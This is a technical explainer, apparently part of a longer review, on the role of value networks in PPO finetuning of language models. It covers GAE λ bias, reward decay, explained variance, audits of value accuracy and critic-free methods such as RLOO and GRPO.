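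In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested the effect of λ in a deliberately easy setting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a success rate of nearly 100%. With a variant of PPO that limits the change in each token's probability instead of the probability ratio, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. With PPO's ordinary clipping, the reward collapsed even at λ = 1, so removing this source of bias doesn't guarantee a stable run.

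### Can developers plug in any value function?

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, propose training the value network with λ = 1 while computing the policy's advantages with λ = 0.95. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They justify the two settings by deriving that using an arbitrary value function "does not introduce additional bias to the policy gradient".

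The derivation writes the advantage as a weighted average of estimates that extend different numbers of tokens ahead, minus the prediction for the current prefix. It then correctly drops the current prediction, because it is a baseline. But each estimate that stops before the end of the response also contains a prediction for the prefix where it stops. Those predictions remain in the last line of the derivation, and their errors don't cancel.

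A value function that outputs 0 everywhere is a simple counterexample. With λ = 0, the last token gets the whole reward as its advantage and every other token gets 0. PPO would never learn to pair the numbers, although the true gradient for that choice is 0.167. With λ = 0.95 and attempts of equal length, the pairing step keeps 90% of its gradient because only two steps follow it. It would keep 0.6% if 100 tokens followed.

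Schulman and colleagues show that λ < 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. An accurate value network therefore introduces no bias at any λ, whatever λ it was trained with. Using different λs for the policy and value networks also adds no bias by itself, so the claim holds as long as the value network is accurate.

### Starting from a reward model

When Yuan and colleagues applied PPO with λ = 0.95 to problems that need long reasoning, the responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and was unlikely to favor short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that the value network's predictions rose over the course of the response and that the advantages were highest at the start.

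One explanation for the bias is that the value network is commonly copied from a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses. It tends to give less complete texts lower scores, but even a one-sentence prefix should have a high value if the policy is likely to finish the response well.

Suppose a response has four steps and its final score is 0.7 whatever the policy writes. Every prefix then has a value of 0.7, and every true advantage is 0. A value network copied from a reward model might output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 before steps 1 through 4.

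| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value before the step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Prediction before the step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each step seems to improve the response by 0.2 until the predictions reach the right level. The advantage of a step includes the apparent improvements after it, so the earliest step gets the most credit.

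### Why would responses get shorter?

Yuan and colleagues argue that these inflated advantages make the policy favour early tokens over late ones and so write shorter responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inflation is the same for every token the policy might write first, so it cancels in expectation. The inflation is also largest with λ = 1, where the expected update is exactly right.

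The update shortens responses only if it favours stopping over continuing. Suppose the policy could end the response before the first step and still score 0.7. Stopping receives the real score, so its advantage is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With λ = 0, continuing is credited only with the next predicted value, so its advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both advantages should be 0, but because the one for stopping is larger, the update makes the policy more likely to stop.

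With λ = 0.95, continuing gets an advantage of 0.57, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. But this response has only four steps. If the predictions rise from 0.1 to 0.7 over 1,000 tokens, each token adds 0.0006, and λ = 0.95 counts only about the next 20 of these increases. Continuing then gets about 0.012, while stopping still gets 0.6. Even if stopping early cut the score to 0.3, its advantage would be 0.2, and the update would favour stopping even though it is the worse choice. With λ = 1, continuing gets 0.6 and the preference for stopping disappears.

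In maths, a response that stops before giving an answer normally fails, so pressure towards shorter responses probably falls on optional text, such as a second check of the result. A value network initialised from a reward model is likely to score a prefix higher if it has moved on to the final answer than if it has just started checking, which would favour skipping the check.

The shortening disappeared when Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on responses from the fixed starting policy. This is good evidence that the initialization caused the problem, but it doesn't show how, because both explanations predict this result. The original account may also be partly right, since a shift shared by every next token no longer cancels exactly when the ratios are clipped.

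A value network copied from a reward model can also make predictions on the wrong scale. The checker in these experiments gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but a reward model's scores may fall outside that range. During the preliminary training, the value network's loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the network first adjusted to the range of the rewards, then learned which tokens help. Starting from the supervised model instead avoids the misleading scores on unfinished text, but the new scalar head starts with no information about rewards.

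### The final reward fades with distance

Better initialization doesn't remove the problems that arise during training. One is that when λ is below 1, the final reward gets less weight the further a token is from the end of the response. With 100 tokens left, λ = 0.95 gives the reward a weight of about 0.006. With 1,000 tokens left, λ = 0.99 gives it a weight of about 0.00004. Qi and colleagues allowed even longer responses, of up to 24,000 tokens, in one experiment.

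Yuan and colleagues call this the decay of the reward signal. It does harm only when the predictions that take the reward's place are inaccurate. The observed reward is the only part of the estimate that could correct those predictions, and it has almost no influence on the estimates for early tokens.

This problem is less severe for robots. Schulman and colleagues rewarded their walking robots at every time step (a hundredth of a second), mainly for forward speed. With λ = 0.96, the estimate covers about the next 25 steps. Each of those steps brings the robot a reward, whereas the next 25 tokens in the middle of a long maths solution bring none.

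The decay can also change which responses the policy prefers. If the predictions are close to zero, λ works like a discount on the final reward. Early tokens in a short correct response then get more credit than those in a long one. With a reward of −1 for failure, a long failed response also gets a smaller penalty than a short one.

The same weights affect the value network's training targets when developers compute each target as the old prediction plus the GAE advantage. Suppose the network predicted 0.5 for every prefix of a correct response, which earns a reward of 1. With λ = 0.95, the target for the prefix before a token with 100 more after it is only 0.503. Targets near the end are much closer to 1, so those predictions improve first. In the next batch, the improved predictions raise the targets for prefixes about 20 tokens earlier. If the network learned each prefix separately, the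 reward would take about 50 batches to affect the start of a 1,000-token response. In practice, updating the prediction for one prefix also changes the predictions for others, so learning can be faster, but the policy is changing at the same time.

Yuan and colleagues question whether the reduction in noise justifies the bias. In robotics, the return is the sum of many rewards and varies widely. A response to a maths problem has one reward with two possible values, and the value network can learn from it directly with λ = 1 for its targets.

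### Targets that contain the network's own predictions

The real reward has substantial weight only in the targets near the end of the response. For earlier tokens, the targets consist almost entirely of the network's own previous outputs. Accurate values would match these targets on average, so the method is sound in principle. But many inaccurate sets of predictions match them almost as well, because nearby prefixes tend to have similar predictions.

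Yuan and colleagues also connect these targets to instability. Each training step treats the target as fixed, but the target is computed from the network's parameters, so it changes when the step updates them. If the target is instead the observed return, it doesn't depend on those parameters, and the update is ordinary regression.

The usual measure of a value network's quality can conceal the problem. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for:

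$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a network that always outputs the same number. It goes below 0 if the predictions add more error than they remove.

Suppose every prefix of every response has a 0.7 chance of success, but the value network's predictions rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 over 1,000 tokens. All the variation in the predictions is error. With λ = 0.95, the training target differs from the prediction by only about 0.012 except near the end. The explained variance is about 0.93 when measured against these targets, but about −0.14 when measured against the rewards the responses actually received.

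Qi and colleagues found this pattern in a real run with λ = 0.99, where the explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training was unstable. A reported explained variance therefore means little unless we know which targets the researchers used.

### Predictions outside the possible range

If the reward is always 0 or 1, every true value lies between 0 and 1, but the usual scalar head can output any number. Qi and colleagues observed predictions outside this range in their small test. Limiting the outputs to the range made that setting stable, even with λ = 0.99.

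If the network outputs 1.3 after the pairing step, bootstrapping with λ = 0 gives that step an advantage of 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, but no step from a prefix with value 0.4 can have a true advantage above 0.6. The next step, counting the pairs, leads to a value estimate of 0.9, so its advantage is 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4, although the policy did it correctly and its true advantage is 0.

When every observed return is 0 or 1, training on those returns pulls value predictions outside that range back toward it. Bootstrapped targets pull them back much less, because a prediction of 1.3 becomes part of the targets for earlier prefixes and can push those predictions out of range too.

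Returns have a fixed range only when the reward is bounded. Reward model scores are often unbounded, and a KL penalty in the reward can push the return below 0 or above 1. An extreme value prediction is then harder to recognize as an error.

### A policy that keeps changing

A prefix's value depends on the policy as well as the text. The prefix with the sum written out has a value of 0.4 when the policy goes on to pair the numbers one time in three. If training raises that to two times in three, the value of the same prefix becomes 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.65. A network that still predicts 0.4, which was correct before, now underestimates the value by 0.25.

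With λ = 1, this again adds only noise. With λ = 0, the step that writes out the sum gets 0.25 too little credit compared with alternatives whose values haven't changed. Such errors are unlikely to cancel, because the network's estimates lag most on the kinds of prefix where the policy has improved most.

Developers usually give the value network a higher learning rate than the policy. Yuan and colleagues set it twice as high, and Qi and colleagues set it ten times as high. Neither study measured how far the value network still lagged behind the policy.

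In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence that the value network's lag behind the policy matters. In their maths experiments, PPO with a pretrained value network learned faster at first than methods without one, but its lead shrank as training continued. They suggest that the network became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. However, they tested reliability directly on new sets of problems, not on later versions of the policy, so other explanations remain possible.

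They also asked GPT-5 to predict whether a smaller model would complete its partial solutions correctly. GPT-5 was less accurate than an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on the smaller model's results. They attribute the gap to GPT-5's lack of information about the policy. A strong mathematician might similarly struggle to predict which mistakes a particular student will make.

VAPO is a later method that includes the changes Yuan and colleagues proposed. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (Shao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions whether a changing policy could make the value network forget the values of rare but important lines of reasoning, and how far errors spread through bootstrapping. It offers no data on either.

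### One observed outcome per prefix

Even with a fixed policy, most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once in training, so the value network has to estimate their values from the outcomes of similar prefixes.

A value network trains on many prefixes but far fewer independent outcomes. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per iteration in their small test. If each had 1,000 tokens, the network would train on about a million prefixes but only 1,024 outcomes, because every prefix of a response has the same target. A network with billions of parameters can fit these outcomes by memorizing features of individual responses that are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, such as an unusual phrase in the first line.

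Repeated prompts also make it easier for a value network to memorize. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question over a run, so a network could learn how often the policy succeeds on each question without learning to evaluate a solution. They suggest that memorization works for early steps, which resemble the training data, and fails for later ones, which are more varied. Their measurements of the error at different points in a solution fit this hypothesis, but they didn't test it separately. Their PPO runs used λ = 1, so the wrong predictions added noise but no bias to the policy's updates.

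Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting too. Their policy did worse on AIME when they pretrained the value network for 150 steps than when they stopped at 100. The drop was clear on only one of their four measures, so it is weak evidence.

Memorization affects the policy the same way bias would, even though it may not bias the predictions in the statistical sense. The observed outcomes are unbiased samples of the value, and if many networks were trained on fresh data, their errors might average out. But a PPO run has only one value network at a time, and when PPO bootstraps from a wrong output, sampling more responses doesn't remove the error.

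### How hard is it to judge half a solution?

More data would help with memorization, but it may not help if the prediction itself requires too much computation. For example, if the policy counts 174 pairs instead of 173, that one-digit error could drop its chance of success from 0.9 to almost zero. To predict the drop, the value network has to check the arithmetic as it processes the text.

If the value network can't distinguish a correct count from a wrong one, it will output about 0.9 after either. With λ = 0, the wrong count then gets an advantage of 0, and the multiplication after it gets −0.9 even if the policy multiplied correctly. With λ = 1, both steps get −0.9.

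Sudoku is a more extreme case. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a policy to fill in one cell per turn. A number can break no visible rule but still make the puzzle impossible to complete, so judging a move requires knowing whether the partly filled grid has a solution. They point out that an ordinary value network would have to solve much of the puzzle to make its prediction. Showing the value network the answer helped more here than in their other three experiments, though they think the length of the task may also have contributed.

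Shan and colleagues make a more general argument from computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A standard value network computes its output from a prefix in one pass through a fixed number of layers. This depth limits how many operations it can do one after another, however large the layers are.

The argument relies on two classes of problem, P and TC⁰. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the hardest of these, called P-complete problems, need many successive operations. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the circuits can grow wider as the input gets longer. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Other work had constructed decision processes in which computing the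 value is P-complete. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, no such transformer can compute those values in one pass for inputs of every length.

A transformer that can write out intermediate steps doesn't have the same limit. It can solve every problem in P if the length of its chain of thought can grow polynomially with the input's length. The policy writes its reasoning before its answer, but the standard value network has to evaluate that reasoning without writing any steps of its own.

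The theory concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't show that predicting success on ordinary maths problems is P-complete. A value network could also be useful with approximate predictions. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that theory and practice also differ because a real network can write only a limited amount of reasoning.

If one-pass prediction is the obstacle, making the network larger shouldn't help much. To test this, they trained value networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data separately for each size. The average error was about the same at every size, and it varied widely between seeds.

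The lack of improvement with size fits the theory better than the variation between seeds does. A limit on what the network can express would set a minimum error for every run. If some runs do much better than others of the same size, most of them haven't reached that minimum, and something in the training must be keeping their error above it. Noisy outcomes could be part of the reason, but they are unlikely to be all of it, because networks that wrote out their reasoning before predicting learned from the same kind of outcomes, and their errors did fall with size.

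## How accurate are value networks when they are measured?

Kazemnejad and colleagues took the value network from a carefully tuned PPO run and compared its predictions with values estimated from sampled continuations. They found large errors, even though the standard measure of the network's quality looked good.

### The audit with 256 continuations

The main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B, a model pretrained on mathematical text, during finetuning on the MATH dataset. At each step of a solution, Kazemnejad and colleagues treated the average reward of 256 continuations as the true value. They compared this value with the value network's prediction and with the average reward of nine continuations, which their own method, VinePPO, uses instead of a value network.

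An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The value network's accuracy started low and gradually rose to about 65%. The nine-sample estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time throughout training.

The nine-sample figure is surprisingly high. If the true value is 0.5, an average of nine rewards can never be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. For any value between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of being that close is at most about 27%. Most steps must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where nine samples are usually enough. Even in these clear cases, the value network often gave high values to steps from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to steps from which it almost always succeeded.

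The network's average error also grew during a solution, while the error of the nine-sample estimates shrank. This fits their suspicion that the network memorized early steps, but a network whose output depended only on the prompt's difficulty would show the same pattern. True values move towards 0 or 1 as a solution progresses, so a prediction that stays at the starting value gets worse. In the problem of summing 1 to 346, such a network would output 0.4 for every prefix, which is correct until the policy pairs the numbers and 0.5 too low after that.

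A network with inaccurate predictions could still rank steps correctly, for example if all its predictions were too high by the same amount. To test the ranking, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the one with the highest prediction also had the highest true value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The value network's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while the nine-sample estimates identified the best step with high accuracy.

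Ties make the ranking result harder to interpret. If all five steps lead to certain success, all are equally good, but a strict comparison would count only one as correct. Nine-sample estimates would tie in the same cases as the 256-sample ones, so they could score better than a network whose outputs almost never tie exactly. Kazemnejad and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties, but this doesn't affect the errors on clear cases.

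They repeated parts of the audit with RhoMath 1.1B, a smaller model, and with GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They plotted these results in the appendix but did not give the numbers. On both datasets, the nine-sample estimates had a lower average error than the value network.

### How can explained variance be high when ranking is poor?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked whether the value network was simply undertrained. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which they took as a sign that it was well trained. It seems odd that a network could explain most of the variation in values and still rank next steps little better than chance.

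An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value network outputs 0.95 for every prefix that follows an easy prompt and 0.05 for every prefix that follows a hard one. Half of all responses succeed, so the rewards have a variance of 0.25. After subtracting the predictions, the remaining variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The explained variance is therefore

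$$1 - \frac{0.0475}{0.25} = 0.81 .$$

This network can't rank any two steps in a solution, because it gives them the same value.

The calculation uses observed rewards as the target, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues used the sampled true values. With their target, the example network explains at least as much of the variance. Before the first step, its predictions are exactly right, so it explains all of the variance. By the end of the responses, when every true value is 0 or 1, it explains 81%.

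In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove that a value network can explain some of the variance in rewards only if its average prediction is higher for successful responses than for failed ones. The example network easily meets this condition, with averages of 0.905 and 0.095. But the whole difference comes from differences between prompts, because the network makes identical predictions for a right and a wrong response to the same prompt.

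With less extreme prompts, a network that output only the prompt's success rate would explain less of the variance in rewards, for example a third if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The example therefore shows that a network could reach an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 by learning only difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the audited network did.

The audited value network may also have been undertrained. Kazemnejad and colleagues list a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with no search over alternatives, so the value network probably learned at the same rate as the policy. Shan and colleagues used a rate five times as high for their value network. A higher rate might have improved the audited network, but no one has tested this.

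### What explained variance does measure

With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that explained variance against observed rewards is then exactly the share of the advantages' variance that the value network removes. The network in the example would be a very good baseline, since it removes 81% of the variance, but it would be useless for deciding which step deserves the credit.

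*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of models that use tools, relies on value networks for the second purpose. It computes the advantage of a segment of a response as the prediction after the segment minus the prediction before it. On responses outside the training data, the explained variance reached 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a larger one. *Knowing When to Ask* argues that the sign of a difference is reliable only if both predictions are accurate, and that higher explained variance makes them more accurate. But errors shared by both predictions cancel in the difference, and the example network gets every difference wrong except where the true difference is zero. Researchers need to measure the accuracy of the differences directly to check step-level credit.

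Explained variance is also hard to compare across tasks, because even perfect values can't predict every reward. Suppose all the responses are attempts to sum 1 to 346. Before the first step, a perfect network outputs 0.4 for all of them and explains none of the variance. After the second step, it outputs 0.9 for the one-third of attempts that pair the numbers and 0.15 for the rest, assuming the other approaches are all equally good. It then explains 52% of the variance. A reported explained variance of 0.5 could therefore mean that the value network is nearly perfect, or that it has learned little beyond which prompts are hard.

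Negative explained variance is easier to interpret. When it is measured against observed rewards, it means that the average reward would be a better baseline than the predictions. *EVPO* (2026) finds that negative explained variance reliably indicates a harmful value network. It also tests whether bad predictions cause bad training, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the outputs of a converged network, and concludes that they do. With rewards of 0 or 1, noise of that size lowers the explained variance by at least 0.36.

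Explained variance is even less informative when the targets are bootstrapped. In Qi and colleagues' unstable run, for example, it approached 1. They then trained the value network on the observed rewards, keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy, and explained variance, now measured against those rewards, fell to a plausible level. Judged by that drop alone, the value network would have seemed worse, but the policy learned faster and more steadily.

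### Do value networks learn more than the difficulty of the prompt?

*Hista and Numca* provides the direct evidence that ordinary value networks learn little beyond problem difficulty. The study trained a value network on responses from a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so the network didn't have to keep up with a changing policy. On about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 maths problems, it then compared the network's predictions with a baseline that gave every prefix the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt.

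| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses | 0.164 |
| Value network, on data outside its training set | 0.161 |
| Value network, on its training data | 0.152 |

The value network in this table was trained with λ = 1. With λ = 0.95, the errors were 0.169 on new data and 0.158 on the training data. On science questions, the value network's error on new data was 0.220, slightly higher than the group average's 0.215.

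Each reference value came from only 20 continuations. Where the true value is 0.5, the mean of 20 rewards is off by about 0.09 on average, so part of every error in the table comes from the reference. This noise could hide real differences between the methods. But the study also compared the two sets of predictions directly, which doesn't require a reference, and found that the differences clustered tightly around zero, so the value network had nearly reproduced the group average.

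The value network came close to the group average on data it hadn't trained on, even though the group average used 40 real outcomes for each prompt. The network seems to have estimated how difficult each prompt was well, but it added almost no information about the steps.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that, in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths, the value network's predictions barely changed from one step to the next, even where the sampled values changed sharply. It calls this problem value flattening. The same effect appeared in a small artificial decision process and grew stronger as the number of states increased. The paper attributes it partly to the value network's loss, which favours similar predictions within a response.

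Predictions can also move in the wrong direction. *TPPO* (2026) describes a test that compares how the network's predictions and the sampled values change between two points in a response. Suppose the network's output falls from 0.4 to 0.3 when the policy pairs the numbers, although the true value rises from 0.4 to 0.9. With λ = 1 and a correct final answer, the pairing step gets an advantage of 0.6 and the routine counting step after it gets 0.7. With the true values, they would get 0.6 and 0.1. These errors only add noise to the update, but a good value network would reduce that noise.

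### Do repaired value networks do better?

The audited network started from the supervised model and learned while the policy was already changing. Shan and colleagues instead used the preliminary training and observed-return targets that Yuan and colleagues proposed, so their tests show how accurate an ordinary value network can be with better training.

Their policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. To test prediction error, they sampled 16 continuations from each of 14,190 prefixes, taken from responses to 1,024 problems. The mean squared error was 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26. Noise in the reference values can account for less than a quarter of the squared error.

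The network's squared error changed on problems from other sources. It doubled to 0.131 on MATH problems, which are easier than the training problems, giving a typical error of about 0.36. On the harder AIME problems it was only 0.052. That needn't mean the network is better at telling which AIME attempts will succeed, since the policy presumably fails most of them and a network that always predicted a low value would also have a low error.

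For the ranking test, Shan and colleagues generated eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems and estimated each segment's value from 32 continuations. Segments in their experiments averaged about 120 tokens.

| Number of candidates | Chance of guessing the best | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% |

The network picks the worse of two candidates about 40% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, unlike most of the results in the audit by Kazemnejad and colleagues, but it is still weak. Some of these apparent mistakes come from noise in the reference values, which are averages of 32 rewards. If two candidates have true values of 0.5 and 0.6, these averages rank them correctly only about four times in five, so even a perfect network would score below 100%. But noise can't explain the whole shortfall, because value networks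 that wrote out their reasoning first chose correctly 71% of the time.

Liang and colleagues came closest to repeating the original audit, sampling 256 continuations per prefix for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave the ordinary PPO value network 50 steps of preliminary training, following Yuan and colleagues, but its predictions were still widely scattered around the sampled values. Given two prefixes near the end of their responses, it identified the better one about 78% of the time.

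That figure is much better than the 60% in Shan and colleagues' test, but Liang and colleagues used an easier task. They compared prefixes from different responses, which can contain entirely different solutions, whereas two possible next steps after the same text usually differ much less in value. PPO needs to distinguish between such steps to assign credit to them, and a value network can do well on Liang and colleagues' task without being able to do this.

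### Small models and short solutions

All the policies in these audits had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the tests used mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and tested one PPO recipe, with settings they had chosen using the 1.1-billion-parameter model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which produces less varied responses than a temperature of 1. When they used a temperature of 1, their PPO run with the 7-billion-parameter model diverged. They think the more varied responses made the value network's task harder, so the conditions in the main audit may have been relatively favourable.

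The tests of repaired networks also used fairly short solutions. Responses in Shan and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,000 tokens at the start of training, and Liang and colleagues turned off their models' long reasoning mode. Qi and colleagues trained on much longer responses, but they reported explained variance and did not compare predictions with sampled values. No one appears to have repeated the test of ranking alternative next steps on responses that long.

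The compute required is one likely reason. For a 1,000-token solution with ten steps, sampling 256 continuations per step at an average of 500 tokens each takes about 1.3 million tokens. For a 10,000-token solution measured at 30 points, sampling 256 continuations per point at an average of 5,000 tokens each takes about 38 million. Results from short solutions may not hold for long ones, because a policy that checks its work can recover from a wrong step. Each step might then change the chance of success less, which would make the steps harder to rank but ranking errors less harmful.

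## What happens when the value network is removed?

If a value network learns little beyond the difficulty of each prompt, developers can measure that difficulty directly by sampling several responses and averaging their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues describe a general shift from PPO towards methods that do this. For the 7-billion-parameter models in the earlier memory estimate, removing the value network reduces total memory use from 252 GB to 140 GB.

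Dropping the reference model, which is used to compute the KL penalty, can save more memory. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. Training then needs neither a reward model nor a reference model, and only the policy's 112 GB remain.

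### Treating the whole response as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO solves problems that language-model finetuning mostly doesn't have. In robotics and games, the policy usually starts from random parameters, and a single noisy update can ruin it. A language model has already been through pretraining and supervised finetuning, so at each step it puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. They expected this to keep the noise in the policy gradient manageable. If so, there is no reason to accept bias from a value network to reduce that noise.

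They also questioned the practice of treating every token as a separate action. The reward comes once, at the end, and appending a token always has the same result. One can therefore treat the whole response as a single action that the policy takes in a single state, the prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit. REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992, applies to it directly:

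$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right].$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this is the ordinary policy gradient with the same weight, $R - b$, on every token. The expected update doesn't change, but different parts of the response no longer get separate credit.

The simplest baseline tested was the average of all rewards so far in training. It needs no value network, but it is the same for every prompt. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% on another, a baseline of 0.5 is far from the expected reward on both.

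The bandit argument shows that using a single weight per response is legitimate, but not that it has no drawbacks. In the problem of summing 1 to 346, the reward also comes only at the end, yet most of the credit belongs to the pairing step. The argument about noise also depends on response length, because the noise in the gradient grows as responses get longer. Ahmadian and colleagues used a context of 512 tokens.

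### The 2024 experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to write summaries and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. They repeated the conversation task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference texts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, gives each response a baseline equal to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

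| Method | Value network | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1, no clipping | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 32 points on the Llama task. But setting PPO's λ to 1 and dropping the clipping closed 20 points of that gap, with the value network still in place. On the Pythia tasks, the same changes closed about a quarter of the gap for summaries and half for dialogue. So a good part of PPO's deficit came from how it used the value network.

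Bootstrapping is the more likely cause. In a separate test, the reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, because clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a typical batch.

The comparison between the value network and the running average is stronger evidence against value networks. A trained network that sees the whole prefix should easily beat a running average that ignores the prompt, but the network did slightly worse on all three tasks. Either it had learned very little, or better baselines mattered little on these tasks. RLOO's higher scores suggest that better baselines did matter, although some of its lead may come from drawing more responses per prompt.

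The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for the one trained with RLOO using four responses per prompt, and it probably lost many comparisons because its replies were so short. Bootstrapping from a value network that underrates unfinished text can teach a model to stop early, but Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test whether that happened here.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used small models, replies of a few dozen tokens and an automated judge. But they showed that a policy could learn from human preferences without a value network, at a time when PPO was the default.

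### How the group methods compute the advantage

Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and average $\bar R$. RLOO compares each response with the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so this baseline doesn't depend on the tokens of response $i$, and it adds no bias.

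Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)} .$$

GRPO gives this advantage to every token of the response and otherwise keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping. Liu and colleagues removed the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right":

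$$\hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R .$$

ReMax, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one extra response per prompt. It generates a response $\bar y$ by always choosing the most likely next token, and uses the reward of that response as the baseline:

$$\hat A^{\text{ReMax}} = R(x,y) - R(x,\bar y) .$$

If the policy attempts a maths problem four times and succeeds once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. ReMax normally trains on one sampled response, but we can apply its formula to each of the four.

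| Method | Successful response | Each failed response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| ReMax, if $\bar y$ fails | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, if $\bar y$ succeeds | 0 | −1 |

(Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here. GRPO's advantages are then 1.5 and −0.5.)

ReMax's baseline is unbiased for the same reason as RLOO's, since $\bar y$ doesn't depend on the sampled response. When the reward is 0 or 1, however, the baseline is also 0 or 1, so the policy learns only from successes on some prompts and only from failures on others.

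The Dr. GRPO advantages are exactly three quarters of the RLOO advantages. In general, taking $R_i$ out of the group average gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} .$$

Dr. GRPO's baseline includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled tokens. This does little harm, because it shrinks the update by the same factor for every response and leaves its direction unchanged. The factor is 1/2 when two responses are sampled and 15/16 when sixteen are. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, and Venkatraman and colleagues both give this relation. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that a slightly higher learning rate compensates for such a constant factor.

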